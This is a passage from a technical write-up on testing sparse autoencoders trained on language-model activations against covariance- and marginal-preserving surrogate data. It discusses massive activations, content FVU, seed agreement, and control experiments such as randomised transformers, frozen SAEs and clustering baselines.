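The training and held-out sets should also contain the same mix of text positions, because Lubana and colleagues found that activations occupy more dimensions later in a text. In a stationary surrogate they built for comparison, the number of dimensions stayed nearly constant.

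### Test a linear statistic first

An SAE's reconstruction error depends partly on the data's covariance. If the surrogate spreads its variance over more directions than the real data do, an SAE will reconstruct it less well even when neither dataset contains sparse features. A linear statistic detects this mismatch before an SAE is trained. The check is compulsory because surrogates failed such tests in Kugiumtzis's time-series results.

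A convenient check on the surrogate is the share of variance left after projecting the data onto a fixed number of principal components. Delisle and Tan computed a version of this as a baseline. In GPT-2, PC1 and the next 64 components left 54 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, compared with 14 per cent for an SAE with 64 active entries. A sound surrogate should reproduce the 54 per cent to within the spread between surrogate draws. A difference between the SAE's 14 per cent on the real data and its result on the surrogate is informative about nonlinear structure only if the surrogate passes this check.

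Delisle and Tan also tried choosing the 64 largest components separately for each token, which left 36 per cent. This version doesn't work as a linear check because the choice depends on the whole distribution of the data, so real and surrogate data could differ even if their covariances matched perfectly.

### Matching the SAEs

SAEs trained with the same settings can differ in sparsity. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on the internal vectors of two image models and on covariance-matched Gaussian surrogates of those vectors, using the same penalty on the coefficients. For one layer of the model SigLIP, the SAEs trained on real vectors used 223 active features per token and left 9.6 per cent of the variance unexplained, while those trained on surrogates used 819 and left 10.6 per cent unexplained. At equal sparsity, the gap in unexplained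 variance would almost certainly have been much larger.

A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest coefficients for each token, so the number of active entries is the same for the real and surrogate data. With a sparsity penalty, the analyst has to adjust its weight separately for each dataset until the average number of active entries agrees, which is hard to do precisely. Delisle and Tan aimed for 64 active entries with penalised SAEs and got between 49 and 74. The error matters because halving k from 64 to 32 in their GPT-2 experiments raised the unexplained variance outside PC1 from 14.9 to 18.3 per cent. Running the test at several values of k shows whether a result depends on the exact sparsity.

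The optimiser settings should not favour either dataset. If the analyst tunes the learning rate on real activations and reuses it for the surrogates, some of the real SAE's advantage may come from the tuning. Tuning on both kinds of data with the same effort avoids this problem.

### Seeds and surrogate draws

Training several SAEs with different seeds on one dataset shows how much the result varies with initialisation and batch order. Measuring how much it varies between samples from the null hypothesis requires separate surrogates. The test needs at least 19 of them to reach p = 0.05, however many seeds are used for each. Training one SAE on each surrogate and one on the real data takes 20 runs, or 40 if the statistic compares two seeds.

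If the analyst averages the real-data result over five seeds, each surrogate result must also be averaged over five. Otherwise the real result would contain less training noise than the surrogate results, and the two would not be comparable under the null hypothesis.

Small seed variation can also make trivial differences look convincing. In one set of GPT-2 runs, the unexplained variance outside PC1 averaged 13.9 per cent, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.03 percentage points. A change of 0.1 points would be about three standard deviations but of no practical interest. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with partly frozen ones, using three seeds each. Variance explained differed significantly in all 30 comparisons, but two measures of usefulness did so in only 21 and 20.

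### How massive activations distort SAE scores

Delisle and Tan tested how massive activations affect two common measures of an SAE's quality, which are how much variance it explains and how much removing a feature harms the model. They used GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama-3.1 models and two Gemma-2 models. For most models, they trained five TopK SAEs on middle-layer activations from 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each dictionary had four entries per dimension and 64 active entries per token.

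A feature's importance was the increase in the model's prediction loss when that feature was set to zero. A feature counted as shared if another seed's dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In seven of the ten models, the most important features recurred less often than features in general, although one would expect them to recur most reliably. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another seed's dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

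PC1 explains this pattern. It accounted for 69 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the nine models listed below, and the top features recurred least often in the models where its share was largest. The table separates total FVU from content FVU, which is the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1. The last two columns give the percentage of the top 50 features that recurred, first for standard SAEs and then for SAEs trained after removing PC1.

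| Model | PC1's share of variance (%) | Total FVU (%) | Content FVU (%) | Top 50 shared, standard (%) | Top 50 shared, PC1 removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 0.44 | 14.1 | 5.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9 | 2.04 | 11.3 | 47.5 | 81.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1 | 1.03 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 0.86 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 | 1.28 | 28.4 | 4.0 | 95.5 |
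| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 0.83 | 25.5 | 39.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 0.04 | 33.0 | 6.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 4.67 | 20.8 | 87.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 6.67 | 21.7 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

For Llama-3.1-70B, where they compared only two seeds, sharing rose from 38 to 84 per cent.

The top features fail to recur because a TopK SAE can build PC1 in infinitely many ways. Let v be the direction of PC1 and u any direction at right angles to it. The dictionary could contain v itself, or it could contain the pair

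d₊ = v cos θ + u sin θ and d₋ = v cos θ − u sin θ.

Giving both members of the pair the coefficient a/(2 cos θ) produces exactly av, because the u parts cancel. TopK limits only the number of active entries, so it does not favor v. Each seed produces its own set of partly aligned features, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. They found 38 to 106 tiles per model, and at most 2.6 per cent of them recurred in another run.

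Tiles look important because removing one member of a pair disrupts the cancellation between them. If θ is 80 degrees, removing one member causes a squared error of 8.3a², whereas removing both causes an error of a². Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1. In four of the affected models, this reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage.

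A penalty on coefficient size should favour v, since the pair needs a larger total coefficient to produce the same vector. Adding this penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or error. But the number of partly aligned features grew from about 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73 per cent of the top 50, although most of them now recurred. The penalty clearly made the solution more reproducible, but one aligned feature replacing the tiles does not fully explain how.

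### Why total FVU can hide a difference

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the variance while leaving 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, total FVU is a weighted average:

FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content.

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is negligible and content FVU is about 1/(1 − w₁) times total FVU. For Qwen this factor is about 890. The approximation held to within 0.2 per cent in all nine models where Delisle and Tan measured it.

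A marginal-preserving surrogate keeps the massive activations and the covariance, so PC1 dominates it too. If the content FVU were 33 per cent on the real Qwen activations and 50 per cent on the surrogate, the difference would be large, but the variance explained would be 99.96 per cent for the real data and 99.94 per cent for the surrogate. Anyone comparing only the variance explained would probably conclude that the surrogate is just as easy to reconstruct.

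The opposite error is also possible, where the total FVUs differ for reasons unrelated to sparse features. The ratio of total FVUs reflects the ratio of content FVUs only if the error along PC1 is negligible in both datasets. In Qwen, leaving 0.04 per cent of PC1 unexplained would roughly double the total FVU. A surrogate whose spikes coincide slightly less often than the real ones could cause an error of that size.

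The main statistic should therefore be content FVU on held-out tokens, with the error along PC1 reported separately. The PC1 direction should come from the real training data and stay the same for every surrogate, since otherwise the two scores would measure error in different parts of the space.

Content FVU still gives extra weight to the few tokens with massive activations. In Qwen, these tokens made up 1.9 per cent of the total but accounted for about a quarter of the error outside PC1. Reporting content FVU for the remaining tokens as well shows whether a difference extends to ordinary text.

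### What content FVU can detect

The earlier example of 100 rotated sources shows how large the effect of joint sparse structure can be. Suppose the dictionary contains every source direction with both signs and k is 4. On average, one source is active per token, and more than four are active on only about 0.4 per cent of tokens. The SAE would leave about 0.4 per cent of the variance unexplained.

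In the surrogate, about 53 of the 100 columns are nonzero at a typical token. A dictionary containing the coordinate axes could use its four entries for the largest values, which would leave about 73 per cent unexplained. A trained dictionary would probably leave somewhat less unexplained, but it could not come close to 0.4 per cent.

Real activations will give a much smaller gap. Variation in token norm and non-sparse dependence also affect content FVU, so attributing a lower value on the real data to joint sparse structure requires a comparison with the norm-matched surrogate and some description of the features.

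### Agreement across seeds

Features that recur when training starts from a different seed seem more likely to reflect the data than the training run. In a typical comparison, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M and paired their features one to one to maximise average similarity. Of these features, 53 per cent had a counterpart at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions. Adding a third SAE reduced the share of unmatched features in the first SAE from 47 to 35 per cent, and wider SAEs agreed less. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) uses the same criterion and also finds more agreement in smaller SAEs.

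The 53 per cent sharing rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Activations have much more variance in some directions than in others, which could lead separate SAEs to similar features even without sparse structure. A cosine of 0.7 is far above the 0.13 or so expected for a random direction's best match among 3,072 others in 768 dimensions, but that comparison ignores the uneven variance. Surrogates have the same uneven variance, so SAEs trained on them provide a better baseline. If those SAEs shared 50 per cent of their features, the real rate of 53 per cent would be much less impressive than if they shared 10 per cent.

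The statistic depends heavily on the type of SAE. Delisle and Tan found that dictionary-wide sharing in GPT-2 was 47 per cent with TopK and 78 per cent with a penalty on coefficient size. It can also be high for the wrong reason, because an SAE may learn an entry along a spiky column in every run. Restricting the statistic to the most important features without first removing PC1 makes it worse, because tiles would dominate the comparison in both the real and surrogate data. Agreement is more useful as a supporting statistic than as the main one.

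### Alignment with single dimensions and kurtosis

The remaining statistics describe the kind of features the SAE has found. No published source appears to have tested them for this purpose, so the claims below are derived from their definitions.

For a dictionary direction f of length 1, the effective number of dimensions is

1 / (f₁⁴ + f₂⁴ + … + f_d⁴).

The effective number of dimensions is 1 for a feature along a single axis, d for one that spreads evenly, and about d/3 for a random direction. It is a better measure than the largest entry alone because massive activations often occur in two dimensions together. For example, a direction proportional to LLaMA2-7B's average values of 2,557 and −1,507 has an effective number of 1.6, although its larger dimension holds only 74 per cent of its squared length.

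This statistic can misclassify tiles. Suppose PC1 lies along one spiky column, and a tile has 10 per cent of its squared length along that column and the rest in random directions. In 768 dimensions, the tile's effective number is about 76, so it counts as a distributed feature even though it mainly reconstructs a single column.

A more basic problem with the kurtosis of feature activations is that any SAE produces sparse activations by design. With 64 of 16,384 entries active, a typical feature is active at one token in 256. If its active value were constant, its excess kurtosis would be about 251 on any dataset, including Gaussian noise, so a high value reflects the sparsity setting.

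A better method is to project the held-out activations onto the feature's direction and measure the excess kurtosis of the result, which is zero for Gaussian data. However, suppose the spiky column reaches 1,000 at one token in 1,000 and every other column is an independent Gaussian with variance 1. The projection onto the tile described above then has an excess kurtosis of about 975, so the tile would be mistaken for a feature that is both heavy-tailed and spread over many dimensions.

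The surrogate guards against this mistake because it contains the same spikes, so an SAE trained on it should also produce tiles. The comparison should count, for each SAE, the features with both a high effective number of dimensions and a high projected kurtosis. If the counts are similar, massive activations may account for the features found in the real data. Repeating the comparison without PC1, or with a penalty on coefficient size, shows whether tiles are responsible.

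### Scoring explanations when surrogate rows have no text

Researchers often judge features by whether a language model can describe them. The model reads excerpts that activate a feature and writes a short explanation, and a second model uses that explanation to predict which new excerpts will activate the feature. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that such scores measure the quality of the explanation and cannot distinguish genuine features from spurious patterns. EleutherAI found a significant number of features that scored well but appeared with only one of two seeds.

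The procedure does not work on surrogate rows, because each row combines values from many different tokens and so corresponds to no text. Attaching excerpts to the rows at random would not help, because explanations could then predict activations no better than chance. The real features would score higher by construction, so the comparison would show only that real activations come from text.

Instead, one can train a dictionary on surrogate data, freeze it and run it on held-out real activations. Its features then respond to actual tokens, so the same scoring procedure works for them. If the null hypothesis is true, the dictionary trained on real data and those trained on surrogates come from the same kind of process, so the ranking argument still applies. A small difference in scores would suggest that the marginals and covariance are enough to produce features that are explainable on real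 text.

The sparsity has to match on the real activations, where it may differ from the sparsity on the surrogate. TopK largely ensures this match. The comparison should also use features that fire about equally often, because how easy a rarely active feature is to explain depends on the excerpts available.

Li applied surrogate dictionaries to real data in this way, but compared effects on the image model rather than explanations. He removed a feature found by a real SAE, separately removed its closest match in another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. When both SAEs were real and differed in seed, 1,057 of 2,560 pairs passed for SigLIP and 1,790 for one layer of DINOv2. When the match came from a surrogate SAE, none passed for SigLIP and one passed for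 DINOv2. The surrogates were Gaussian, so the result doesn't show how many pairs would have passed with surrogates that kept the real marginals.

### Treating the outliers directly

One alternative to using the surrogate is to remove the massive activations that cause the problems. Delisle and Tan tested several ways of doing this.

#### Removing PC1

Their main method, bypass, subtracts each activation's component along PC1, trains the SAE on the remainder and adds the component back to the reconstruction. Content FVU fell by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in eight models and by 33.9 per cent in Qwen. The harm from replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction fell by up to 44 per cent. Some of the improvement comes from freeing active entries, since at tokens with massive activations a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active entries for features aligned with PC1.

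Adding PC1 back is essential. In Llama-3.1-8B, fixing PC1's coefficient at its overall average raised the prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for each token position left the loss at 2.60, so PC1 seems to mainly mark token position in this model.

Bypass changed which features rank highest much more than it changed the dictionary as a whole. Sharing across all features was between 44 and 68 per cent with or without bypass, and average accuracy on text classification changed by less than one percentage point. Explanation scores for the top features rose in five models but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2, each of the new top 50 features affected the loss much less, by an average of 0.014 instead of 0.097.

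#### Dropping tokens

Leaving out first tokens is simpler, but how well it works depends on the model and even on how the text is prepared. Delisle and Tan refitted PC1 on different sets of tokens, with these results for texts of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens (%) | Without first tokens (%) | Without first and special tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
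| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start-of-text token | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |

In Pythia and Qwen, massive activations evidently occur at other tokens too, but filtering by activation length can remove them. For SAEs released for Qwen3-8B, excluding tokens whose activations were more than five times the median length removed about 0.8 per cent of the data. This reduced the ratio of content to total FVU at the early and middle layers from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03.

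An SAE trained without the excluded tokens does not work on them. A GPT-2 SAE trained this way performed slightly better than a standard one on ordinary tokens, but its squared error on the full data was 3.5 times the variance.

#### Whitening

Whitening replaces a centred activation x with C^(−1/2)x, where C is the covariance matrix, so that every direction has the same variance. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) describes whitening as a standard step in older sparse coding methods that stops training from favouring high-variance directions. According to Delisle and Tan, that work found better performance on classification tasks but less accurate reconstruction.

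In Delisle and Tan's comparison on Qwen, whitening reduced content FVU by 39.4 per cent and bypass reduced it by 37.6 per cent, each with 64 coefficients. Whitening also raised total error to 2.4 times the standard value. The similar reductions in content FVU are unsurprising, because they added a constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable. In Qwen that constant was about 300 times the average variance outside PC1, so whitening mainly shrank PC1 and did little to most other directions. On Gemma-2-2B, whitening slightly increased content FVU.

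Whitening also does not remove heavy tails, because it only rescales each direction. A single rarely active dictionary entry can still reconstruct a spiky direction, and whitening changes only how much that direction counts toward the total error.

#### Combining treatments with a surrogate

Removing PC1 can leave heavy tails in other columns, and none of these treatments provides a baseline. A surrogate provides one but doesn't fix the SAE's problems, so it makes sense to use it alongside these treatments.

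Tokens should be dropped before building the surrogate, so that it copies only the rows in the test. PC1 should be removed afterward, using the direction computed from the real data for both datasets. If it were removed beforehand, rank remapping would put some variance back along that direction. Whitening should also come afterward, using the real data's covariance matrix for both datasets, because a surrogate built from whitened data would preserve the marginals of the whitened coordinates instead of those of the model's own dimensions.

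## What existing control experiments show about sparse features

Searches of recent preprints found no published test that compares transformer activations with marginal-preserving surrogates. The searches did not cover forums or code repositories, so an informal test may exist. Li's experiment from the previous section comes closest, but its surrogates are Gaussian and its activations come from image models. Neuroscientists use marginal-preserving surrogates on recordings with many channels, as in *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings*. Those surrogates disrupt dependence between electrodes by design, including covariance, which a test on activations has to preserve.

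The closest experiments on language models changed the transformer or the SAE instead of randomising the activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the transformer, and Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of the SAE at random values. An informal experiment replaced the SAE with clustering.

| Control | Held fixed | Randomised or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights (Heap and colleagues) | Text and architecture, and in one version the token embeddings | The transformer's weights |
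| Noise embeddings (Heap and colleagues) | Trained weights | The link between a token and its embedding |
| Frozen SAE parts (Korznikov and colleagues) | Real activations | Some of the SAE's directions |
| Clustering | Real activations | The SAE itself |
| Gaussian surrogate (Li) | Mean and covariance | Marginals and all other dependence |
| Marginal-preserving surrogate (no published run found) | Marginals and covariance | All other dependence between columns |

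### Transformers with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each dictionary had 64 entries per dimension, with 32 active per token, and training used 100 million tokens of web text. They compared the trained models with three randomised versions:

- the public checkpoint from before training
- a copy with every weight matrix redrawn from a Gaussian that has the trained matrix's mean and variance
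- the same kind of copy with the trained embeddings left in place, so that each token still starts from its learned vector

Another control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh Gaussian noise every time the token occurred. A token then has no consistent vector, so an explanation of a feature should predict nothing.

Heap and colleagues scored explanations of 100 features per SAE by having a language model use each explanation to judge whether the highlighted tokens in an excerpt activate the feature. The scores for trained and randomised transformers were much closer to each other than to the control's. Variance explained followed broadly the same pattern, which held for other dictionary sizes and, in two models, with a billion training tokens. In the version presented at ICLR 2026, they claim this similarity for "many settings" and recommend routine use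 of randomised baselines.

Heavy-tailed marginals are unlikely to explain the random networks' high scores. Massive activations develop during training, and random Gaussian weights have the same distribution for every coordinate. Each column of a random layer's output is a random projection of the layer's hidden values, so by Dasgupta and colleagues' theorem it should look like a mixture of Gaussians with different scales. Only the random network that keeps the trained embeddings could have spiky columns. SAEs can therefore score well without spikes, though spikes may still affect the scores of trained models.

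Token identity is a better explanation. Suppose each word in a large vocabulary has a fixed vector of 512 standard Gaussian numbers, and one word makes up 0.1 per cent of the text. That word's projection onto the direction of its own vector is √512, or about 22.6, while other words' projections are around 1 in size. The excess kurtosis in this direction is about 113, even though each column is nearly Gaussian as long as a few words don't dominate the text. An SAE can learn an entry for the word, which would be easy to explain.

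A marginal-preserving surrogate of these vectors would have almost no excess kurtosis in that direction, so the test would reject the null hypothesis even though the network has learned nothing. The rejection would be correct because the words do form sparse directions spread over many dimensions, but training did not create those directions. With the noise embeddings, the vectors entering the first layer are independent Gaussian rows, which satisfy the null hypothesis exactly.

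Heap and colleagues measured how much features depend on single tokens. For each feature, they took the excerpts that activate it most strongly and computed the entropy of its activation across different tokens, which is low if one token accounts for nearly all of the activation. Entropy was generally lowest in the randomised models, and it rose with depth in the trained models. Sampled features from randomised copies of Pythia-6.9B fired on "tasks", "small" or the fragment "lat", whereas one from the trained model fired on several words in phrases about economic development.

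Interpretability researchers who replied online accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring. An explanation such as "fires on this word" is the easiest kind to predict from, so single-token features raise the average score. In 2023, Anthropic had trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token features, along with others that fired on seemingly arbitrary text. Heap and colleagues' measurements also support the reply. In randomised models, features spread over more tokens (those with higher entropy) tended to score worse, but some high-entropy features of trained models scored well. Similar average scores therefore do not show that trained and randomised models have similar features.

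### A Gaussian comparison on word vectors

The same paper also comes closest to a surrogate test on language data. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on GloVe vectors, a public set of 300-dimensional vectors for individual words, and on Gaussian data with the same mean and variance. They compared how sparse the SAEs could be at each level of variance explained.

The first comparison used synthetic data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time. SAEs were much sparser on these data than on the Gaussian control at the same variance explained. The difference was much smaller after both datasets passed through a small random network, because the network made even Gaussian input easier to describe sparsely. This may help explain why SAEs do so well on random transformers.

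The gap between GloVe and its Gaussian control was smaller than the gap for the synthetic features, and it is hard to interpret because Heap and colleagues describe the control as matching the mean and variance, not the covariance. Correlations between columns, heavy marginals or joint sparse structure could each produce the gap. The experiment also used a single random seed. A marginal-preserving surrogate would remove the first two explanations. With 300 columns there are only 44,850 correlations to match, so trying the method here would take little computation.

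### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues used unmodified activations but restricted what the SAE could learn. Their "frozen decoder" fixes the dictionary's directions at random values, and their "frozen encoder" does the same for the directions that determine when an entry is active. In the "soft-frozen decoder", each dictionary direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

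In the paper's summary, these baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They score 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Interpretability again measures how well a language model can predict activations from an explanation. Probing measures how well the single most useful entry classifies texts, for example by sentiment. Editing tests whether swapping entries can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

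The baselines behind these figures differ by measure. The table below shows the starting values that Korznikov and colleagues used for each kind of frozen SAE in their main comparison. It covers layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active entries per token over a batch, here at 160.

| SAE | Variance explained | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
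| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | – | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder, so no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The interpretability score is 0.87 in the abstract but 0.88 in the main text.

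The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out full alignment but not partial alignment. If w is a starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, the SAE can learn

d = 0.8w + 0.6f,

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The best match among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.09. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. The scores therefore do not depend on the full freedom to move, but these SAEs can still learn a good deal about the data.

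In Llama-3-8B, similar editing scores are weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE explained none of the variance and classified texts at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, while the fully trained version scored 0.527.

Heavy marginals could account for some of the similarity in reconstruction, because the trained and frozen SAEs both receive the same spikes. The soft-frozen SAE left 21.5 per cent of the variance unexplained and the trained one 14.8 per cent, so the soft-frozen SAE's error was about 45 per cent larger. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations can put most of the variance along PC1. Where they do, both SAEs can explain much of the total variance just by reconstructing that direction.

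Spikes are a less convincing explanation for the probing scores, since a value that marks the start of a text carries little information about sentiment. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the dictionary's size explains the scores, because some of its tens of thousands of entries will match a concept by chance. Drawing the frozen decoder's directions from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance, instead of uniformly, raised its variance explained from 0.430 to 0.570.

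### Features that exist but are not recovered

Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiment shows that SAEs can miss features even when the data consist only of features. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active per vector. They counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary entry had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally frequent, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features. The other three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent features. On real activations, TopK had no comparable advantage over its frozen versions, so Korznikov and colleagues regard its success as an artefact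 of the simplified data.

Heavy marginals cannot explain these failures. If the features are equally frequent and all have strength 1, each column has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.14. The excess kurtosis along a feature's own direction is about 0.28, because the other 19 or so active features obscure that feature. The rotated sources in the earlier set of four examples had an excess kurtosis of 97, with only one source active per token on average. A surrogate test based on kurtosis could therefore have little power when many features are active at once, even if a well-chosen SAE could recover them all.

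### Clustering as a rival description

SAEs might also reconstruct activations well only because the activations form clusters. An informal experiment tested this on Pythia-70M with k-means clustering, which represents each vector by the nearest of K centres. This resembles a TopK SAE with one active entry. With as many centres as the SAEs had entries, about 4,000 or 16,000, clustering explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance in layers 3 and 4. Basic SAEs did about as well, and better ones often exceeded 90 per cent.

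The original figures were higher, but the experimenter corrected them after readers noticed an inconsistent definition of variance explained. The experimenter judged that the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs. In a rough replication on GPT-2, another researcher explained about 87 per cent of the variance with clustering and 95 per cent with an SAE that had 32 active entries.

The experimenter also wrote that the comparison needed a baseline of random Gaussian data, then posted a tentative result with a warning not to trust the code. No checked version turned up in the searches, but a calculation shows what to expect. If Gaussian data have equal variance in d dimensions, information theory limits the share of variance that K centres can explain on new data to

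1 − K^(−2/d).

With 512 dimensions and 16,384 centres this is about 3.7 per cent, so a score above 70 per cent would be remarkable.

Unequal variance changes the answer substantially. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 82 per cent of the variance in Pythia-70M. Along a single Gaussian direction, 16 well-placed centres leave about 1 per cent of the variance unexplained. With a Gaussian surrogate of that covariance, 16 centres could therefore explain about 81 per cent of the total variance, within the range reported for clustering. If the variance along PC1 came from rare spikes of nearly fixed height, two centres would be enough, one for the spiking tokens and one for the rest.

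Covariance or heavy marginals could thus account for most of the clustering result, if PC1 was about as dominant in the clustered data. Running k-means on a marginal-preserving surrogate and measuring the variance explained outside PC1 would test this without training any SAEs.

### Using known features to measure power

The power of a surrogate test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when joint sparse structure is present. Researchers cannot measure this probability on real activations because they don't know the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides large synthetic datasets with known features, which could be used to measure it.

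Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. The generator draws a Gaussian number for each feature, with correlations between features, and activates those whose numbers exceed a threshold. It also arranges many of the features in a hierarchy, where a feature can be active only when its more general parent is. The activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths, plus a constant offset.

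This use of correlated Gaussians resembles the surrogate test's null hypothesis, but here the Gaussians control the features rather than the columns. The random directions then mix the features, so the columns do not have a Gaussian copula. The null hypothesis is therefore false by construction, and a good test should reject it.

Estimating the power would involve four steps:

1. Generate many datasets and build a marginal-preserving surrogate of each.
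2. Train identical SAEs on the datasets and the surrogates, and compute content FVU or another chosen statistic.
3. Count how often a dataset beats 95 per cent of the surrogates.
4. Repeat with weaker features, or with more of them active at once, to find out where the test stops working.

An SAE of the recommended size takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one H100 GPU. Testing 100 datasets separately, with 19 surrogates each, would require 2,000 SAEs and take 500 to 670 hours. Because all the datasets come from the same generator, they can share a pool of 100 surrogates instead. This would require 200 SAEs, take 50 to 67 hours, and estimate the test's power with a standard error of about five percentage points.

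The benchmark needs two changes to be useful here. Its features point in random directions, so no column has large spikes, and a surrogate that ignored the marginals would do nearly as well as one that preserved them. Adding massive activations to a few columns would test whether the surrogate handles them correctly. A second dataset should satisfy the null hypothesis, to check that the test rejects it only 5 per cent of the time. This dataset could use 768 independent features, each along its own axis, as in the earlier aligned-features example.

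Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also vary the vectors' lengths, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5 to match a layer of Pythia-160M. By the earlier formula, this variation alone gives an excess kurtosis of roughly 0.37 in every direction, so the power estimate should also include the norm-matched surrogate.

The benchmark results also show why rejecting the null hypothesis differs from recovering features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used each dictionary entry as a detector for its closest true feature and measured its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE design averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained most of the information that the SAE missed.

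An SAE can reconstruct its input well without recovering the right features. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose dictionary entries one at a time and subtract each before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance and recovered the features even less well. A surrogate test based on reconstruction error could therefore correctly reject its null hypothesis even when the dictionary's entries are wrong.

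The ranking of SAE designs depends on the set-up too. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the data from smaller subsets of their dictionary, recovered features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. They did worst of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues ran on the same benchmark with different settings and a different measure of recovery, so estimates of power should cover more than one design. These estimates will also depend on the generator's assumptions about how many features real models have and how strongly the features are correlated, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge they do not know.

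### Two readings of the evidence

The control experiments show that no standard score can establish by itself that an SAE has found the features a model uses. A sceptic could go further and argue that SAE scores mostly reflect the data and the metrics. On this view, random transformers produce explainable features because the text already contains distinct words, large dictionaries contain useful entries by chance, and clustering captures most of the variance.

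A more favourable reading is that SAEs recover learned structure that these scores measure badly. The features of trained transformers respond to a wider range of tokens, especially in later layers, and fully trained SAEs reconstruct activations better than frozen ones in every comparison. Li's matching results, in which SAEs trained on Gaussian surrogates failed almost completely, also support this reading. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both present their results as criticism of the evaluation methods, and neither group claims that SAEs learn nothing. The evidence fits a mixture of the two readings, and the proportions probably differ between layers.

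A marginal-preserving surrogate could help most with the reconstruction results. For the frozen SAEs, one could train the full and soft-frozen versions on both real and surrogate activations. If freezing raises the error by about 45 per cent on the surrogate too, the marginals and covariance are enough to explain the advantage of learned directions. If freezing makes little difference on the surrogate, the advantage depends on other structure in the real data.

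Probing and editing need real text, so one would have to score surrogate-trained dictionaries on real activations, as with explanations in the previous section. If the surrogate-trained dictionaries scored as well as dictionaries trained on real data, the scores would not be evidence of joint sparse structure.

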